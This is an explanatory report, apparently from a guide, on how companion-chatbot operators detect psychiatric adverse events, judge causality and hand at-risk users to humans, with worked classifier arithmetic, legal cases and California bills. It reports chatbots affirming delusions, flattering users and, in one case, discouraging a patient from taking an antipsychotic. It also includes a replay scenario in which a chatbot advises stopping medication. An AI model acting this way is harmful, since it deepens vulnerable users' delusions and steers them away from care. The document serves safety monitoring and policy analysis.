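If the companion chatbot's users resemble ChatGPT's, 0.15% of its 2 million weekly users, or 3,000 people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The true share could well be higher, since people who seek out a companion may be lonelier than most. The operator's classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the people who show these signs, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it flags 1% of the people who do not.

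The classifier correctly flags 2,700 people and misses 300. It also flags 1% of the other 1,997,000 users, which adds 19,970 false alarms. Only 12% of the roughly 22,700 people it flags show the signs it is meant to detect. Most of its alarms are false, even though it is right about 99% of unaffected users, because unaffected users far outnumber affected ones.

| Signs sought | Specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Correct share of flags |
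|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (3,000 people) | 99% | 2,700 | 19,970 | 300 | 12% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (3,000 people) | 99.9% | 2,700 | 1,997 | 300 | 57% |
| Psychosis or mania (1,400 people) | 99% | 1,260 | 19,986 | 140 | 6% |

Raising the specificity to 99.9% removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but the classifier still misses 300 people a week. In practice it might miss more, because the easiest way to increase specificity is to raise the score at which the classifier flags someone, which also makes it miss more real cases. If sensitivity fell to 70% as a result, the classifier would miss 900 people a week. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

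The calculation above applies the 99% specificity to each person's whole week. If engineers had measured it on single conversations, the classifier would wrongly flag many more people, because the average user has five conversations a week and each could cause a false alarm. If errors were independent, the chance of getting through all five without one would be 0.99⁵, or about 95%, and the classifier would wrongly flag about 98,000 people a week. The real number would be lower because errors cluster in the same users (a crime novelist might trigger a false alarm every night). An operator that publishes a specificity should say whether it applies to messages, conversations or people.

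False alarms are bad for users too. Clinicians at Grow Therapy found that the safety model was unnecessarily interrupting conversations with people who had panic-like symptoms and sending them to crisis resources. The company reset the thresholds, and Scult and colleagues, some of whom work there, report that false alarms fell while the model detected real concerns as well as before.

Even a correct flag is not always a new adverse event, because many of the 2,700 people will be the same as the week before. Staff would need to merge repeated flags into one case and grade it before counting it.

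### Why single messages mislead

The invented student who came to believe that radio broadcasts contained messages for her might ask on the first night how stations choose their playlists. On the third night she might mention that she has hardly slept, and on the fourth she might say that a song answered her question. A classifier that read these messages separately would probably pass the first two and might take the last for a joke, because the messages are alarming only when read together.

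A chatbot's behaviour can also deteriorate gradually over a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users. A language model played a user with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or obtaining permission for something risky. Each simulated user talked to one of nine chatbots for up to ten turns of one message and one reply. Another model scored the chatbot's behaviour in each turn from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The audit ran every combination three times, producing 810 conversations.

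Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, and it increased more steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis than with the other three vulnerabilities. In some conversations the scores climbed gradually, while in others they jumped after the first turn and stayed high, or rose and then fell. Many of the replies, such as reassurance or agreement, would usually be helpful but did harm because they reinforced the particular user's problem. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that filters that check one response at a time, the dominant kind today, largely miss this harm.

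Researchers tested whether an early correction helps. They replaced the first reply to score 7 or more in a conversation with a calmer version, then let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in the unaltered conversation, and a modest difference persisted over five turns. This is a reason to run detection during conversations as well as afterwards for the records.

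The audit probably overstates how quickly ordinary conversations deteriorate, because the simulated users were trying to provoke a failure. It also tested the models without the filters and memory that companies add, and newer versions mostly did better than older ones. But its conversations lasted only ten turns, which is short for a companion chatbot, so it can't show what happens after three hours. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When 27 clinicians rated a sample of exchanges, their ratings correlated with the scoring model's at 0.49, but with each other's at only 0.41.

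An operator could solve part of the problem by scoring each new message together with everything before it in the conversation. That would still miss the student if she started a new conversation every night. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one remedy, "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI reports that, in tests that spread the risk over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. The work does not cover psychosis or mania, where Weilnhammer and colleagues found the steepest escalation.

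### Finding what the classifier missed

The worked example assumes 300 missed users, but a real operator has to estimate the number. At Grow Therapy, clinicians read a random sample of conversations that the system did not flag, plus additional ones that were unusually long or scored poorly on quality.

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare misses. The 300 missed users would be among almost 2 million unflagged ones, or about one in 6,600. Clinicians who read the conversations of 1,000 unflagged users would most likely find none of them, and the operator might wrongly conclude that its classifier missed nobody. It would do better to oversample conversations that scored just below the threshold, then correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the total number of misses. It should also check whether the classifier had flagged the person in every case it learns of another way.

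Outsiders can test for missed events by posing as users. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, did this with the version of ChatGPT for teenagers. In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. The system sent two alerts across 450 prompts in the assessment, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

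The test is good evidence that parents cannot rely on the alerts, but it does not show which part of the system failed. The classifier may have missed the messages, a reviewer may have judged them not serious enough, or an alert may have been sent but never arrived. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges the first kind of failure in a related system, which sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists what the public could not learn when the product launched, including how often the system fails to send an alert and how long alerts take to arrive.

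Most of the delay comes after the classifier flags a conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name someone for the company to notify if they seem at serious risk of self-harm. A trained person reviews each case before OpenAI notifies the contact, and the company aims to finish that review in under an hour. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with disturbing content in millions of messages, so the speed of detection depends heavily on staffing.

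### Reports from users

Users can report problems that an operator's classifiers were not built to detect. In March 2025, OpenAI executives received emails from people who had had strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. These emails were an early signal because the company was not yet scanning for psychological distress.

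But the people in most danger are often the least likely to complain. Someone with a delusion may believe that the chatbot has revealed the truth, and someone with mania may feel better than ever. The retired man who talks to the companion chatbot for six hours a day says he is happy with it. People who have died can't report anything, and people in hospital may not be able to. User reports therefore reveal bad replies better than bad outcomes, and an operator should expect many reports of rude or dismissive answers for each report of a crisis.

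A report can arrive within minutes of an event or several months later. The operator controls part of this delay, because a message about a suicidal friend could wait for days in the same queue as billing questions. A separate button for safety reports would help, especially if it attached the relevant conversation with the user's permission. The operator should also read praise and forward concerning messages to the safety team, such as an email thanking the chatbot for revealing the user's divine mission.

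### Families and clinicians

Relatives and clinicians can report what happened to the person, which is missing from the logs. They may know about a hospital admission, a lost job or a death, and what the person was like before using the app.

Families often don't know that a chatbot was involved. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother had noticed poor sleep and anxiety and attributed them to a job search. In such a case, the company has the warning signs and the family knows the outcome, but neither can connect the two alone. A family may not find the conversations until weeks or months after a death, and may never find them if it can't unlock the phone.

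Clinicians face a similar gap unless they ask patients about their use of AI. Even when they do, confidentiality limits what they can send to a company without the patient's consent. An operator can make reporting easier with a form that requires neither an account nor the patient's name. Matching the report to a conversation is harder. If someone writes in saying he is a user's brother, the operator should search its records, but it should not send him the transcripts based only on an email.

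A scheme like Trusted Contact could also help operators learn what happened to users after a conversation. If the user had consented in advance, an operator that notified a friend could ask that friend a week later whether the user was safe and whether they had needed medical care. The operator could then replace some "unknown" severity grades with grades based on the answers, although only for users who had named someone.

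### News and lawsuits

Press coverage is a good indication of what outsiders can see. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* covers 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, which describe 36 separate cases. Of the 61 articles whose outcome the researchers could classify, 35 described a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospital admission. Only two described a nonfatal suicide attempt, although such attempts are far more common than suicides in the general population.

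The evidence in these articles was thin. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61, and police or medical documents in just one. Four of the 71 articles mentioned an alternative explanation for what had happened. The researchers counted articles rather than cases, so a death covered by ten outlets would appear ten times. They also had no count of users, so they could not calculate a rate.

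Lawsuits largely determine which cases become public. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A lawsuit gives reporters a named family, a written complaint and often a transcript, while a person who recovers after a week in hospital gives them much less to report. Complaints contain allegations, and lawyers choose which messages to quote. The operator can still use them by comparing the quoted messages with its full logs and checking whether its classifiers flagged anything at the time. By then, a year or more may have passed since the event.

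Public databases of AI incidents have the same gaps because they draw on the news. Mengesha and colleagues searched an OECD database for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm or failed to discourage them. They found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained, compared with one for 2024. They argue that this kind of harm is too private for incident reports to capture, and that researchers need surveys and data from the companies instead.

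### The privacy objection

People tell companion chatbots things they tell nobody else, and scanning makes those disclosures available to a safety department. A former reviewer of ChatGPT conversations told the Pulitzer Center that her job used to feel like reading people's diaries. In the worked example with 99% specificity, staff who checked every flag would each week read the private conversations of almost 20,000 people who had shown no sign of suicidal planning or intent.

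The operator's computers already process every message to answer it, so an automated check adds no human reader until the classifier raises a flag. But the check creates a new record showing that the company believes a named person may be suicidal. A hacker could steal that record or a court could demand it, and EU law gives health data extra protection.

A better reply is to limit who learns what. Scult and colleagues restrict access to conversations to designated quality staff and the patient's own provider. OpenAI says it keeps safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Trusted Contact is optional, and its notifications contain no transcripts. Parents who link their account to a teenager's do not get access to the teenager's conversations, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. Limits on retention make adverse event reporting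 harder, because an operator that deletes its notes after a few weeks may have nothing to examine when a family writes six months later. It could keep a sealed record of serious cases for longer and delete the rest.

The conflict between privacy and safety is sharper when a user may harm other people. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that a user described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and management decided against contacting the police. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in British Columbia. The company's review had reduced the user's privacy without protecting anyone else. An operator that scans conversations should decide beforehand how it will act on what it finds.

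People may stop confiding in a chatbot once they know that staff might read their messages, and this is the hardest part of the objection to answer. Someone who has told nobody else might then show no warning signs anywhere. Hiding the scanning would be worse, because users would eventually find out and then have good reason to distrust everything else the operator told them.

The case for openly scanning for immediate danger is still strong for a chatbot that people use in a crisis, because the operator may be the only one who can notice it. The case is weaker for milder events, whose frequency the operator could estimate by reading a random sample of conversations with the names removed. This would expose far fewer people than searching all 10 million conversations each week.

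## Judging whether the chatbot contributed

After staff find and grade an event, someone has to judge whether the chatbot contributed to it. Drug safety reviewers make this kind of judgment, called a causality assessment, when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. They usually have one patient's records and no comparison group, so they rate how likely it is that the medicine caused the illness.

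Reviewers have not agreed on a best method for assessing causality. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* cites a 2008 systematic review that found 34 methods. Two of them, the WHO-UMC system and the Naranjo scale, are often used.

### Two methods from drug safety

In the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a reviewer reads the whole case and assigns it to one of six categories. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024) lists the criteria for drugs. The right-hand column below adapts them to chatbots.

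| Category | Criteria for a drug | Equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing and response to withdrawal, no other explanation, and a specific, recognised type of reaction, with re-exposure if necessary | Out of reach, because no psychiatric crisis has features that only a chatbot could produce |
| Probable | Reasonable timing and response to withdrawal, with other explanations unlikely | The person got worse soon after harmful replies, their words or actions refer to those replies, and other explanations are unlikely |
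| Possible | Reasonable timing, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event | The timing fits, but illness, drugs or life events could also explain the change |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and another plausible explanation | The problem came first and did not worsen with use, and another explanation is plausible |
| Conditional | More data needed or under examination | Staff are still obtaining logs or medical records |
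| Unassessable | Insufficient or contradictory information that nobody can supplement | Nobody can match the report to an account, or the logs no longer exist |

The Naranjo scale, which researchers at the University of Toronto published in 1981, replaces this overall judgment with ten questions. The instructions in *LiverTox*, from the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, assign points to "yes" and "no" answers and 0 to "do not know". A total of 9 or more rates the drug as a definite cause of the reaction, 5 to 8 as a probable cause, 1 to 4 as a possible cause, and 0 or less as a doubtful one.

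| Question | Yes | No | Use for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive reports of this reaction already exist? | +1 | 0 | Not yet, since published cases leave other causes open |
| Did the event appear after the first use? | +2 | −1 | Good evidence from logs, but onset may be unclear |
| Did the person improve after stopping? | +1 | 0 | Hard to interpret if treatment began at the same time |
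| Did the event return on re-exposure? | +2 | −1 | Rarely known, and unethical to test |
| Could another cause alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | Usually yes |
| Did it return when the person took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | No equivalent |
| Did tests find a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | No equivalent |
| Did it worsen with a higher dose or ease with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | Logs show hours of use, but distress can also increase use |
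| Did a similar product cause a similar reaction before? | +1 | 0 | Known only if someone asks |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Requires medical or official records |

On this scale, a suicide after chatbot use would usually score 2, which makes the chatbot's contribution "possible". The case gets two points because the death came after the first conversation and one for an official record of the death, then loses one because depression could explain it.

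The score would be the same whatever the chatbot had written. The invented woman, whose chatbot gave her a crisis line and encouraged her to contact her sister, would still score 2 if it had urged her to die. The scale has no question about content because a drug doesn't change from one tablet to the next. An operator adapting it needs to ask whether the replies encouraged the harmful act or made help less likely, and whether the person referred to them or acted on them. The operator can use the conduct grade to answer the first part.

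A scale designed for one kind of harm may also be more consistent. When the general-purpose scale's creators tested it on 63 cases, they found a kappa, which is interpreted like Krippendorff's alpha, of 0.64 to 0.71. But when two reviewers applied it to 225 suspected liver injuries, they agreed on only 45% of them, with a kappa of 0.17. Using RUCAM, a method widely used for liver injury, they agreed on 72%, with a kappa of 0.71. Causality ratings therefore need the same agreement check as severity grades, with at least two clinicians assessing each serious case.

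### Timing

Transcripts give better evidence on timing than most drug reports because every message has a timestamp. However, a symptom may have started before the user first mentioned it.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages for him. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication. He started spending most evenings with a chatbot only later. Someone who saw only the chatbot's logs might conclude that it had started the delusions, but it could at most have prolonged or worsened them.

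*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital with delusions, hallucinations and total insomnia. Her phone held thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. The conversations clearly preceded the crisis, but a log showing that the chatbot came first doesn't establish that it contributed. The girl had also had a cold for a week, and she had a low fever and fluctuating confusion. These symptoms pointed to a possible physical illness, so her doctors investigated that too.

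*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. A reviewer should therefore compare the person's state before and after the replies in question. Counting from the first conversation would attribute every later problem to the chatbot.

### Withdrawal and re-exposure

If a rash fades when a patient stops taking a drug and returns when she takes it again, the drug probably caused it. Even with drugs, the result can be ambiguous. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient whose depression improved when the drug was stopped and came back when it was restarted. The case scored 7, which made the drug a "probable" cause. But the patient had been off the drug for only two weeks, and about a quarter of it would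 still have been in the body. The paper therefore treats the relapse as supportive evidence rather than confirmation.

Nobody knows how long the effects of a conversation last. After deleting the app, a user can still believe what the chatbot wrote, reread saved messages or move to another chatbot. People may also use a chatbot less because they are already recovering, which would make stopping look more effective than it was.

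Treatment can also make it hard to judge whether the chatbot contributed, because patients may stop using it while receiving other care. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT, which told him that he was "not lost in delusion". In hospital, staff barred him from using it and gave him an antipsychotic, sleeping tablets and psychological therapy. He improved over two weeks, but nobody can tell how much the ban helped. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the episode and consider any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

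Deliberate re-exposure would be unethical if it risked another psychotic episode or suicidal crisis. Users sometimes return on their own, and an operator could look for people who got worse, left, recovered and got worse again after coming back. Even this pattern would be weak evidence if the relapse had begun first and prompted the return. Under the Naranjo instructions, an assessor can answer "yes" without re-exposure when the causal link is well known and a test would be unethical, but no such link is well known for chatbots.

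### Other explanations

Most psychiatric crises have more than one plausible cause. An operator could use this to dismiss every case, but the Naranjo instructions specify that a risk factor is not an alternative cause. A history of social anxiety might make someone more susceptible to a chatbot's influence without explaining a sudden delusion. Severe depression can lead to suicide by itself, so it counts as an alternative cause and would normally keep a case at "possible", though it doesn't rule out that the chatbot also contributed.

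Reviewers can often be more precise by dividing an episode into separate events. Shah and Morrin's patient refused the antipsychotic in the emergency department and said a chatbot's advice had influenced him. The transcript shows ChatGPT discouraging him from taking it. The chatbot seems likely to have contributed to the refusal, even though drug use explains the mania better. An operator that recorded only "manic episode, possibly related" would lose its clearest evidence of harm.

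### Deaths that would happen anyway

Suppose that the companion chatbot's users die by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year. This rate is an assumption, and the true one would depend on the users' ages, countries and health. Among 2 million users, the expected number of deaths is:

2,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 180 a year

That is three or four a week, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. At 14 per 100,000, the total would be 280 a year. Nearly all of these people would have used the chatbot shortly before they died, because it has so many weekly users. A recent conversation by itself is therefore almost no evidence that the chatbot caused a death.

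Even if the death rate is normal, the chatbot may have contributed to some deaths. Suppose that each year it contributes to 20 suicides that would not otherwise have happened and helps to prevent 30 others. The total falls from 180 to 170, even though 20 people have died who would have lived without the chatbot.

The background rate gives reviewers a starting point. If 180 deaths were expected without the chatbot, and it contributed to 20 more and prevented none, a death chosen at random from the 200 would have a 10% chance of being one of the 20. Bayesian methods in drug safety start with such a probability and adjust it for the details of the case. A transcript in which the chatbot encouraged suicide an hour before the death would raise the probability well above 10%, while one about recipes would lower it.

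### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, of Orange County, California, died by suicide at 16. His family's lawsuit is one of the best-known claims that a chatbot contributed to a death. Lawyers for seven other plaintiffs wrote a petition asking a court to handle their cases together with the Raine case. They wrote that all eight cases make the same core allegations: that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous, that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing and guardrails, and that the company failed to warn users of the risks.

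The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's design fostered psychological dependency. They point to a memory that stored intimate details, a humanlike manner and a tendency to mirror and affirm users' emotions. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the petition as a partisan presentation.

OpenAI has argued in the wider litigation that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would shield the company from product liability law, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A court could accept or reject that argument without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to a particular death.

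In February 2026, a judge granted the petition over the objection of Matthew Raine, a plaintiff. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covered 12 lawsuits and paused them until a new judge took over. By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 lawsuits in the group before him, and a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

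The public evidence would support "possible" on the WHO-UMC scale. The death followed use of the chatbot, and the family alleges a plausible way the chatbot could have contributed. To choose "probable", a reviewer would have to find other explanations unlikely, which requires complete logs, medical records and accounts from people who knew him. A reviewer who expected to obtain those records soon could reasonably choose "conditional" in the meantime. The Naranjo scale also gives "possible", with a score of 2 if another cause could explain the death and 3 if nobody has established whether one could.

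A reviewer with the full records would look for when his suicidal thoughts began or became more serious, and what ChatGPT wrote just before and after. If he became worse in step with harmful replies and no other cause was likely, the case would move to "probable". If he was already in as much danger before he used the chatbot, and its replies consistently directed him towards help, the evidence for a contribution would be much weaker.

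### What clinical studies show

The largest of the recent clinical studies covers psychosis rather than suicide. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for AI-related keywords in the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, from December 2022 to April 2026. Among the patients whose notes matched, they selected those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read their notes to see what part AI had played.

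Of the 73 patients found, 28 had psychosis that chatbot use had made worse, or 0.013% of everyone receiving mental health care. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Alternatively, clinicians may ask more questions about a first episode and so record more about chatbots. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

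Twenty-four of the 28 interactions (86%) appeared in notes written after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for agreeing excessively with users. That period covers 57% of the study's duration. GPT-4o could explain the increase, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were probably growing too, and Bergson and colleagues state that their design cannot establish causation.

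The 0.013% figure is probably too low, because the search could find only what clinicians had written down. It also measures something different from OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% for psychosis or mania, although Bergson and colleagues say the two converge. OpenAI counted signs of illness in a single week, whatever their cause, while the Vanderbilt team counted patients over more than three years whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use.

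Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with a chatbot's flattery and false statements to produce delusional ideas. They call this mechanism provisional, but it makes a causal link more plausible, and the case reports contain conversations that fit it. However, neither the case reports nor the Vanderbilt study compared similar people who did and did not use chatbots, so they can't show how much chatbot use changes anyone's risk.

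### Why one case is enough to report but not to stop

An operator that waited for proof before reporting would report almost nothing, because the chatbot's contribution to a suicide will rarely be rated above "possible". Waiting would also hide patterns, since three operators might each know of one similar death, and only someone who received all three reports could connect them. *Digital Adverse Events* accordingly defines harmful outcomes by their timing in relation to chatbot use, without assuming a cause. Each report should still include the causality category, so that the recipient can distinguish a probable case from one that nobody has assessed.

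A deployment stop, which withdraws or restricts a model or feature for everyone, needs more evidence. At the assumed background rate, a rule that halted the companion chatbot after any user's suicide would halt it about every two days, even if the chatbot were harmless. In drug safety, a pattern that warrants investigation is called a signal. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* explains that identifying a signal typically takes more than one case report. The centre assesses a series of cases using criteria that Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965, including whether the findings are consistent and whether more exposure brings more harm.

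A single report can still lead an operator to stronger evidence within hours. Engineers can replay the conversation to the same model many times, a form of re-exposure that puts no patient at risk. Suppose the chatbot advises the invented man with bipolar disorder to stop his medication in 40 of 100 replays. If they then find the same advice in other users' conversations, the operator has good grounds to restrict the chatbot's answers about medication, even without proof that anyone was hurt. But the replay is reliable only if the operator has kept the model version, instructions and stored memories that produced the original reply.

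## Handing a person at risk to a human

A person at risk may need help within minutes, while an investigation into the conversation can take weeks. A chatbot can't examine anyone or sit with them overnight, so the operator has to bring in someone who can. The quickest way is to display the number of a crisis line, such as the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which people in the United States can call, text or message online. Many people never use the number, and doing more than displaying it requires staff, deadlines and consent.

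### From a flagged message to help

The table below shows one possible handoff path for the invented companion chatbot. Its triggers use the severity grades for suicidality and harm to others. The time limits are judgments, and the operator should shorten them if people come to harm while waiting.

| Step | Trigger | Time limit | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement and a question about safety | Any mention of suicide, self-harm or hurting someone | The next reply | Not needed, because nobody else learns anything |
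| Crisis line | The same | The same reply, and the details stay on screen | The user decides whether to make contact |
| Conversation pause | Signs of grade 4 danger, or replies from the chatbot that encourage harm | Immediate | Not needed, but users should know beforehand that it can happen |
| Trained reviewer | Every flag, with paused conversations first | 10 minutes after a pause, 1 hour after any other flag | Clear notice at sign-up that staff may read flagged conversations |
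| Clinician | The reviewer suspects grade 3 or 4 danger | 15 minutes after the reviewer asks | The user agrees to talk, or the clinician only advises the reviewer |
| Trusted contact or parent | The clinician confirms serious danger and no other help is on the way | 1 hour after the flag | Adults choose a contact in advance, and children know that a parent may receive an alert |
| Emergency services | Life is in immediate danger and nobody else can arrive in time | Immediate | Ask first, but act without consent to save a life |

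If someone writes that they have already hurt themselves, the reviewer should contact emergency services immediately. But for most of this chatbot's users that step would fail, because the operator knows only their email addresses. An ambulance crew needs a street address, and a user's internet connection often reveals no more than a town. The reviewer would have to ask the person or a contact where the person is. The operator also needs to know each user's country, since 988 is an American service and some users live in the European Union.

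People can think about consent more clearly when they are well, so the operator should invite users at sign-up, and again a few weeks later, to name a contact. The contact need not be a relative. Users also need an easy way to remove a contact, since a woman may name her husband and later leave him.

### What operators do now

Unlike companion chatbots, Grow Therapy's coaching chatbot serves only people who already have a therapist. Scult and colleagues describe its response to risk over 352,649 conversations. If the safety model flags a mild concern, the chatbot checks on the user and offers resources. For example, it may ask someone who describes conflict with a partner whether they feel safe at home. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation and alerts the therapist, who can read the messages and decides whether to restore access.

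This design gives the decision to someone who knows the patient's history. Its main weakness is that the alert appears in the therapist's online portal, and a therapist who is asleep or with another patient may not see it in time. The study reports more hopeful language by the end of 62% of conversations, but this doesn't show how quickly people got help after their conversations were paused.

OpenAI has no therapist to alert, so it relies on people close to the user. It uses Trusted Contact for adults and parental alerts for teenagers, though the parental alerts have proved unreliable. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said its reviewers could refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to others to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

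Banning a dangerous user does not by itself get anyone help. OpenAI did not report one user's violent messages to the Canadian police. According to *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company banned the user's account eight months before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and discovered afterwards that the user had opened another. The moderation policy quoted in the analysis lists warnings, account restrictions and limits on sharing content, none of which brings in a person who could intervene.

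Other companies have taken narrower measures. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Anthropic announced the following month that its Claude app would show a banner with crisis resources when a classifier detected a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, though users would still have to contact those resources themselves.

Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 went much further. They covered AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation, and the operator would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Operators would collect those contacts when minors and elderly users registered. Under the proposal, the user would talk to a person instead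 of only receiving a referral, but operators would need staff who can talk to someone in crisis, which is harder than reading a transcript.

### California's AB 1988

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. In February, Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988, which would have added a mandatory pause for any "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that, in context, reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others.

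The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *AB 1988* (2026) reproduces the bill with its April amendments marked. In the original version, the chatbot would acknowledge the user's distress, give contact details for the 988 crisis line and mention that a pause might follow. If the user repeated or escalated what they had said, the chatbot would stop replying for 20 minutes, with no requirement that a person read the conversation.

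The amended version added review by a human moderator. After a first crisis expression, the chatbot would warn the user that a second within 72 hours would stop the conversation. If that happened, the chatbot would stay silent until the moderator had reviewed the case, chosen a course of action under the operator's published policy and recorded the reasons. The moderator could end the pause, suspend the account, or notify a contact or the authorities. The operator could not describe the pause as a punishment or give the user an assessment of their risk.

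The 20-minute pause brought no human help. The amended pause guaranteed a human review but set no deadline for it, so a user who wrote on Friday night could still be waiting on Monday. Staff at the Board of Behavioral Sciences, which recommended supporting the bill, raised the missing deadline with Pellerin's office and asked what training moderators would need and what evidence supported the choice of 72 hours.

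Another problem with the amended trigger is that it counts statements regardless of their severity. Someone who described a serious plan once would get an automated warning, and the bill would not require a human to review the conversation. Someone who expressed a vaguer wish to hurt themselves on Monday and again on Wednesday would lose access to the chatbot. Waiting for a second statement would prevent many pauses caused by false alarms, but it would help less often for people like the crime novelist, whose writing repeatedly sets off the classifier.

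The committee approved the amended bill by 14 votes to none on 16 April. It had passed the Assembly by 21 May, when it reached the Senate, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026). GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) records three committee hearings in June, all cancelled at Pellerin's request, the last on 26 June. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes three chatbot bills that the legislature passed that session, and AB 1988 is not among them. The bill therefore appears to have died in the Senate.

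One of the bills that did pass is Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Its crisis provisions take effect on 1 July 2027 and apply to operators that allow children to use their chatbots. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is weaker. If the operator determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

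- Notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as soon as practicable, and tell the child. This option applies only if the notice would not risk serious harm to the child.
- Give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or an equivalent crisis line.

An operator can therefore meet this duty with a button that connects to 988, without telling the parent. The operator must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on conversations with the chatbot, which is too late to prevent the harm. An earlier version of the rule, in the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, gave operators 12 hours to notify a linked parent after an account showed a substantial risk of harm. "As soon as practicable" could mean sooner than that, but it would be harder for an outsider to check.

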